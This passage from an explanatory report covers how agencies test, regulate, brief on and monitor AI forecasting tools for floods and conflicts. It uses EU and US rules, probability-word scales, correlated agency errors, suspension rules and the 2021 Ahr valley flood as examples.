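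Under the plan, if fewer than ten storms occur during the trial, the tool can be approved only for limited use, however good its scores are. The province may not extend the trial merely because it is disappointed with the results.

A tool that forecasts new wars could hardly be fully approved under these rules, because too few wars, if any, would start during the trial. It might still be approved for limited uses, such as deciding which embassy updates its evacuation plan or which border analysts watch more closely.

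### What the law requires in Europe

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, is unusual for a law in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers high-risk systems. Providers must supply these systems in a form that allows overseers to understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

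Awareness is a weak requirement, because an official who fears blame for overruling a tool may still defer to it. The article does not require anyone to measure how often users follow wrong output, and it does not mention algorithm aversion. A provider can design an override button, but the workload and blame that discourage people from pressing it depend on the agency.

The article would not apply to many forecasting tools anyway. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, place general disaster forecasting outside the high-risk category for emergency services. This covers software that identifies flood-prone regions or models how a wildfire might spread. A forecasting tool belongs in that category only if its provider specifically intends it to decide when or where to send emergency services. A wildfire system that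 recommends how to allocate staff is high-risk, even though people make the final decision.

However, a tool that helps set priorities for placing firefighters or flood barriers before an emergency is exempt, because human analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm its output. The exemption depends on a human check that can fail through automation bias, and it removes the tool from the article meant to prevent that failure. An agency that relies on the exemption therefore has more reason to run an exercise with planted errors. The guidelines are a draft, so the scope of the exemption could change.

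None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses such as emergency dispatch, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules for those high-risk uses had been due to start on 2 August 2026, according to a timeline from the think tank FPF (2026), which also lists an August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. The 2030 deadline matters for tools already in service before the rules start.

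The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules in July, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It also weakened the duty to train staff. Organizations previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

The Act's military exemption depends on a system's purpose, not its user. The copy of the Act kept by the research group ETO exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so a tool that an army uses for civilian flood relief could still be covered. SAPEA notes that civil protection remains covered unless it clearly operates under a national security mandate. A government that handles a chemical attack as a security matter could therefore use a forecasting tool without the checks required for an industrial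 accident.

### American rules and voluntary standards

A 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health, public safety or access to government services. Before using such a tool, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and compare its expected benefits with those of existing processes. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the tool must examine the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also train operators and keep monitoring the tool. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices.

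The signature and the independent review would make it harder to change a flood trial's pass marks afterwards. But the memorandum sets no sample size or maximum error rate, and it does not require a shadow trial or planted errors. If an agency cannot inspect a vendor's model, it may send the vendor test data and receive the results. The agency should then keep the outcomes to itself, or the vendor could adjust the tool until it passes.

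Whether a tool counts as high-impact also depends on the words "principal basis". The memorandum presumes that safety-critical functions of emergency services are high-impact, and human oversight alone does not exempt a tool. Yet a storm forecaster who consults ten models, one of them AI, could reasonably argue that none is a principal basis for an evacuation. Agencies have reason to read the category narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel agency decided in August that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category.

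The Trump administration has kept the Biden administration's basic approach. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both administrations' memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The memorandum exempts intelligence agencies, which are among the main customers for conflict forecasts, from the minimum practices, though it encourages them to comply.

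The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Testing and validation fall under "measure". According to Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a guide for banks and insurers, no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule. The Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, revised in April 2026, is also non-binding. It calls for validation according to risk and for continuing monitoring. A finance ministry could organize its tests under NIST's four functions, but it would have to choose its own pass marks.

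NIST may help more directly with leakage. In July it announced a platform that will grade AI models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A similar service for forecasting would be valuable, because a model cannot have memorized test data that its developers never had.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, is the most relevant body for weather and floods. It says in *Artificial intelligence* that rigorous verification is essential before AI products go into operational use, but its expert groups are still developing methods for comparing AI with physics-based models. Meanwhile, it supports live pilots, including one in Malawi in which forecasters run an AI model themselves, compare its output with their existing forecasts and judge whether it helps with early warnings. The WMO has also run a pilot study of AI river forecasts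 with Google and the weather and water services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam.

A province can test a flood tool before the new methods are ready. Smart Water Magazine reports that WMO already has guidelines for checking forecasts of river flow at fixed points. These cover only the accuracy of the forecast, so the province would also have to test how officials use it.

EPIFORGE, published in 2021, is a 19-item checklist for reporting epidemic forecasts. Forecasters who follow it state whether they made their forecasts in real time or afterwards, describe their data and model, report uncertainty and, where possible, compare accuracy with a benchmark. These details let a health ministry spot a backtest presented as a live trial. But the checklist is only a standard for reporting, so a paper can satisfy all 19 items even if its model is useless.

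### The cost of waiting

The main objection to such trials is that people may die during them. In the invented flood trial, officials could have saved $64 million a year by following the tool from the start, and in a real trial the losses would include lives. The National Hurricane Center avoided such a delay by letting its forecasters consult AI models before it had years of results.

The size of this cost depends on what the tool would do if it were bad. Let *q* be the chance that it is better than the current method, *G* the yearly gain if it is and *H* the yearly harm if it is not. Using the tool during the trial is worthwhile on average when

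*q* > *H* / (*G* + *H*)

If *G* is $64 million and *H* is $96 million, *q* has to exceed 60%. If officials use the tool only to place boats and sandbags, *G* might fall to $16 million and *H* to $4 million, and *q* would then only have to exceed 20%. This favours using the tool for limited, reversible decisions while the trial continues, and keeping the shadow log for all other decisions.

The formula assumes that the agency learns as much while using the tool as it would in a shadow trial, and that it would withdraw a bad one, but neither is certain. Once officials act on the forecasts, some outcomes change, which makes the forecasts harder to check. A minister who has announced a life-saving system may also be reluctant to withdraw it, even if it performs worse than the old one. An expiry date helps because someone then has to justify keeping the tool.

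Early use is easiest to justify where people have no warnings, since even a mediocre tool may be an improvement. But the WMO cautions that AI models may do less well in regions with few observations, which are often the regions that lack warnings. An agency there could start with warnings that people can follow with little trouble, such as advice to move livestock, and collect the missing measurements at the same time.

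American rules allow this compromise. OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The officer may also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The impact assessment must consider the effects of not using AI as well as those of using it. A pilot could become permanent without ever undergoing the full tests, so its approval should state when it ends and how many events it must cover.

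Pressure to move quickly is also growing in national security, where there is the least evidence. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential directive of June 2026 told security agencies to adopt AI faster. Faster adoption could be sensible for sorting reports or choosing which border to watch. For a decision to strike first, *H* includes an unnecessary war. If that harm were 99 times the gain from a good tool, *q* would have to exceed 99%, and a trial covering only a handful of wars could not establish that.

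## Using an approved tool while the event unfolds

Ministers and commissioners usually get a briefer's summary of a tool's output, a few sentences long, rather than the output itself. The briefer may have ten minutes to write it. The summary should give the probability and its range, the base rate, the tool's record on such events, what relevant information the tool lacks, and what would change the forecast.

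### Rewriting a briefing line

Suppose it is Monday evening, and the flood commissioner has until noon on Tuesday to order an evacuation. The briefing contains this line:

> The AI model assesses with high confidence that flooding on the east bank is unlikely.

The commissioner might well go to bed. But if "unlikely" stands for 30%, the line describes a strong case for evacuating, because the commissioner's threshold is 10%. A better version would be:

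> There is about a 30% chance that the river passes 9 metres at the town gauge by Friday, compared with 2% in an ordinary week at this time of year. The tool has given forecasts near 30% on 40 past occasions, and the river flooded on 12 of them, so the true chance is probably between 18% and 45%. The tool has no information about the upstream dam. The chance rises to about 55% if the upper gauge passes 4 metres by 8 a.m. tomorrow, and falls to about 5% if it does not.

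The whole range is above the 10% threshold, so doubts about the tool's record do not affect the decision. The 8 a.m. reading could change the decision, because it could lower the estimate to 5%. It arrives four hours before the deadline, so the commissioner can put the trucks on standby overnight and decide in the morning.

Readers can also check the first figure against the last two. If the upper gauge has an even chance of passing 4 metres, the last two average 30%, which matches the first. If the briefer had written 55% and 40% instead, at least one of the three figures would have to be wrong, because no average of those two can be as low as 30%.

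### Probability words

Intelligence services mostly express probabilities in words, and the American and British governments publish scales that define those words. The table compares the scale in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, with the one in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

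| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
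| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

A 40% chance of war is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so the same forecast can sound like two different ones. The American term "very unlikely" includes probabilities above and below the commissioner's 10% threshold, so the commissioner cannot decide whether to act from the term alone.

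Many readers do not know the scales. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. When people saw only the words, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. Adding a link to the official table raised the overlap only to 39%, partly because fewer than half of those given the link opened it. Printing the numbers in brackets after the words raised it to 66%. The study did not test ministers, but they are busy and seem no more likely to open a link.

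The British guidance recommends words over numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. That concern is reasonable for an analyst's impression of a foreign leader, but it applies less to a tool that produces a number and whose past forecasts have been scored. Giving a range, as in the rewritten line, also addresses the false precision.

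### Confidence and technical detail

The original briefing line also confuses probability with analytical confidence. In British usage, probability is how likely an event is, and analytical confidence is how sound and stable the basis for that estimate is. A 50% forecast deserves high confidence for a coin toss but low confidence for a coup in a country with no reporters, where the estimate could change tomorrow. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because "high confidence" and "unlikely" together can sound like "almost impossible". A briefer should be equally careful with a language model's answer that includes "90% confident", since that figure does not measure the quality of the evidence behind the answer.

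*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), from the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, examines how to brief British leaders on AI-assisted intelligence. It proposes that analysts reduce a model's technical measures to two, accuracy and past consistency, then combine them into one rating. A single rating is easy to read, but a tool that is excellent in ordinary weeks and poor in floods could get the same "moderate" rating as one that is mediocre at everything. The briefing should therefore also include the tool's record on similar events.

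The researchers also ran an exercise in which they gave 16 senior officials a fictional election threat and output from a fictional AI system. The officials scrutinized the AI's output more than they would other sources, and wanted evidence from elsewhere to support it. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One participant reported knowing too little about AI to feel confident making a decision.

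Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a plainly written text for everyone, technical detail on request, and a short, optional expert briefing just before a major decision. This would probably have helped the officials who fell silent. But the exercise explored what made officials more confident in the AI and did not measure whether they made better decisions.

People can trust AI forecasts too much when experts present them too vividly. Researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School found that when experts showed their AI-based pictures of the future directly to the people concerned, the future looked so certain that laypeople no longer saw a need for expert guidance. When a minister sees a detailed flood map, someone who can explain what it leaves out should be in the room.

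### When the tool and the experts disagree

An expert's forecast and a tool's forecast may seem to conflict because they address different questions. A hydrologist who expects the town to stay dry and a tool that gives a 30% chance of the river passing 9 metres could both be right if the flood wall is 9.5 metres high. Once both forecasts address the same question, the people using them should compare the evidence behind each, and how recent it is, to find out what one of them lacks.

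Suppose a tool gives a 20% chance that a neighbour will attack this week, and an analyst has learned from a secret source that the neighbour's army has cancelled leave. In the past, the army did this before 60% of its attacks and in 10% of quiet weeks. If *p* is the tool's probability and *p*′ the revised one,

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (60% / 10%)

The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. But if newspapers had reported the cancelled leave and the tool's forecast already reflected it, the analyst should leave the forecast at 20%, because raising it would count the same evidence twice. The two likelihoods, 60% and 10%, will often be rough guesses, but writing them down lets colleagues say which one they doubt.

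Sometimes the experts lack information that the tool has, such as overnight satellite data, and in that case they should revise their forecast. If neither the experts nor the tool lacks anything important, their records on similar events should determine how much weight each gets.

Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that forecasting is valuable partly because it gets experts and decision makers to think through the possibilities together. An agency loses this benefit if it stops the discussion once it has the tool's number. Harford's evidence is that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization, which does not show that such discussions improve decisions in a crisis. Still, spending 15 minutes comparing evidence may uncover a mistake on either side.

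Anyone who overrides the tool should record its probability and their own, the time, their name and the evidence the tool lacked. Papin did much of this for Hurricane Isaias by describing how the models disagreed and naming the aids he relied on. After the season, the agency can score the original and revised forecasts, grouped by the reason for the change. It might find that overrides based on news of a dam release improved the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.12, while those based on "experience" worsened it from 0.18 to 0.22. It would then have reason to be wary of overrides based on experience. The record also protects an official who had good grounds for an override that turned out badly.

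### Five agencies with the same model

A leader who hears the same forecast from five agencies will find it more convincing. How much the agreement should count depends on how independent the agencies' errors are. Suppose a tool falsely predicts an attack in 10% of quiet weeks. Five tools with that error rate, whose errors are independent, would all raise a false alarm together in one quiet week out of 100,000. Five copies of one tool, reading the same news feed, would do so in one quiet week out of ten.

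Most cases fall between these extremes. A set of *n* equally accurate forecasts is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. This is the same discount used for floods from the same storm in a shadow trial. The table shows the result for five agencies that each forecast the number of refugees with a typical error of 100,000.

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent forecasts | Typical error of the average |
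|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 60,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 77,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 92,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 |

If the agencies all make the same error, their five forecasts are no more informative than one. A forecast from people with their own sources would add more information than another agency's forecast, even if its typical error was 150,000. If that error was unrelated to the tool's, the best weighted average of the two forecasts would cut the typical error to about 83,000.

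Agencies can also share errors when they buy different models. Those models may draw on the same false report, or one model's output may become another's input. Suppose an aid agency publishes a 70% chance of war and a newspaper reports it. The foreign ministry's tool processes the article and raises its forecast to 70%. The aid agency then cites the ministry's forecast as confirmation, although neither agency has learned anything new about the war. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can build up in this way when models use each other's output.

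*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) recommends that analysts treat model outputs as data points to compare, instead of as finished intelligence. That comparison isn't very useful unless the analyst knows where each output came from. Every forecast should therefore list its model, version and main sources, and anyone combining forecasts should group those with the same origin before counting how many agree. American analysts already have to identify their sources and methods, and to tell leaders when agencies differ significantly.

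### Monitoring and suspension

A duty officer won't know whether the tool's forecast of Friday's peak was right until it is too late to act. But the tool also forecasts the river's level an hour ahead, and the officer can check those forecasts through the night. If the tool's 90% ranges are sound and the river is as likely to be above them as below, it should rise above the range about one time in 20. Three or more such misses in 12 forecasts would happen by chance about 2% of the time if the errors were independent, and somewhat more often in practice because errors in neighbouring hours tend to be similar.

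Bad hourly forecasts are a strong reason to doubt Friday's forecast, but good ones do not prove it right, since a river is fairly easy to predict one hour ahead. In a war, an analyst could check daily forecasts of missile strikes or border crossings in the same way.

The software should also compare each input with the range in its training data. At Altenahr, on the river Ahr in western Germany, the record before 2021 was 3.71 metres, set in 2016 with a flow of 236 cubic metres per second. The flood of July 2021 reached about 1,120 cubic metres per second. That would have been far outside the training data of a model built on the gauge's records, and a range check could have warned users as soon as the river passed 3.71 metres. Reconstructions put the flow of an earlier flood in the valley, in 1804, at about 1,210 cubic metres per second.

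Checking inputs one at a time misses strange combinations. Suppose the levels at two gauges normally rise and fall together, with a correlation *ρ* of 0.8. If *x* and *y* are their distances from average, in standard deviations, the pair's distance from normal is

√[(*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *ρ*²)]

If both gauges are two standard deviations above average, the result is 2.1, which is unusual but not alarming. If the upstream gauge is two above and the downstream gauge is two below, the result is 6.3. The cause could be a broken gauge or debris blocking the river between them, and the tool may not account for either.

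Tools can deteriorate between events too. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data drifted away from the training data. An agency should therefore set its rules for suspending a tool before the season starts. For the flood tool, they might look like this:

| What the duty officer sees | What the tool may still do | What replaces it |
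|---|---|---|
| River above the 90% range in 3 of the last 12 hourly forecasts | Support a warning, but not cancel one | Hydrologists' forecast |
| River higher than any level in the training data | Support a warning, but not cancel one | Hydrologists' forecast and a map of the worst known flood |
| No data from the upstream gauges for an hour | Nothing | Observers at bridges, with evacuation at a fixed river level |
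| A new model version that the agency has not tested | Nothing | The previous version or the hydrologists |

The first two rules still allow warnings, because a tool's low forecasts are no reason to ignore its alarms. The replacement should not depend on the inputs that have failed, and staff need regular practice working without the tool. They should also keep scoring the replacement, because the hydrologists may do even worse than the tool in an extreme flood. The duty officer should be able to suspend the tool without anyone else's agreement, but bringing it back should require a second person to agree.

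### The Ahr valley in July 2021

A warning achieves little if people do not act on it in time, as the Ahr flood shows. The European Flood Awareness System first warned of serious flooding in the Rhine region on 10 July 2021, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Flooding in the Ahr Valley Badge*. On 14 July, the German Weather Service forecast extreme storms and told the states concerned to expect floods. The environment agency of Rhineland-Palatinate issued its highest warning level, and the district administration set up a crisis team. The flood came that night, and 136 people died in the state (Rhein-Zeitung's *Ahrtal-Flutkatastrophe* (2026)).

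The forecasts had weaknesses that a better model might have reduced. According to a paper from the state parliament, the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, the European model used only five of the state's gauges, all on rivers draining more than 1,000 square kilometres. The Ahr drains 746 square kilometres above Altenahr. The state's own agency had newer, more detailed data, but on the day of the flood the river still rose faster than forecast. A year later, Helmholtz Klima's *One year after the flood* said it was still unclear whether excellent rainfall forecasts had led to adequate flood warnings for small basins such as the Ahr's.

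A better model could have predicted a higher peak sooner, but it could not have ordered an evacuation or told people to move upstairs. Such messages did not reach enough of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good forecast arrives in time in 90% of floods, officials then order people out in 50% of cases, the order reaches 50% of households and 80% of those obey. The chance that a household gets out is

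0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 18%

A perfect forecast would raise this to 20%, while getting the order to every household would double it to 36%. The calculation understates the value of a better forecast if a clearer warning also makes officials act faster. Even then, somebody needs the authority to give the order and a way to reach people at night.

Luxembourg had similar trouble in the same floods. The University of Reading's *How Luxembourg flood warnings went without action* reports that forecasts showed a raised risk from 7 July, a week before the worst of the flooding, but the country's warning system could not turn them into effective action in time. According to the study it describes, the cause was the system's structure, most of which has not changed since.

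Germany has improved its warnings, but a model does not change where houses stand or how narrow a valley is. Holger Schüttrumpf, a water engineer, says that 33 German regions have similar geography and that rain like that of 2021 would cause flooding there of a "very similar" extent (Clean Energy Wire).

### Who answers for the decision

More than five years after the flood, Germans are still arguing over who was responsible. The state parliament's inquiry held 47 meetings, interviewed witnesses 226 times and produced a 2,100-page report, according to the disaster-prevention group DKKV. The governing parties then pointed to the failings of the district's former head, while the opposition criticized the state government and lower authorities (Aussiedlerbote's *Thousands of pages on disaster*).

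Prosecutors closed their investigation without charges, and in June 2026 relatives of victims failed to overturn the decision in court (Express' *Eltern von Opfer (22) kämpfen vergeblich*). In December, a state ministry sued to take away the former district head's pension over alleged breaches of duty (Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nach Ahrtal-Flut*). The court in Trier has not yet set a hearing date (Rhein-Zeitung's *Disziplinarklage gegen Pföhler*, 2026).

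Using an AI tool involves a developer, and often a vendor, so more people can blame each other when something goes wrong. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that it is clear who is accountable when people do the analysis themselves. When software does part of it, the agency has to write down who is accountable for what. The developer should answer for the test results it supplied, and the official who approved the tool should answer for the limits on its use. Hughes and colleagues hold the analysts who produce an assessment responsible for judging the model's error rates. The commissioner is responsible for deciding whether to evacuate, and cannot pass that responsibility to the software.

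Whoever reviews the decision later should judge it by what the commissioner knew at the time, not by whether the river flooded. The agency therefore has to keep an exact copy of the briefing the commissioner received and record when it arrived. The plan should also name a deputy with the same power to order an evacuation, in case the commissioner is asleep or unreachable.
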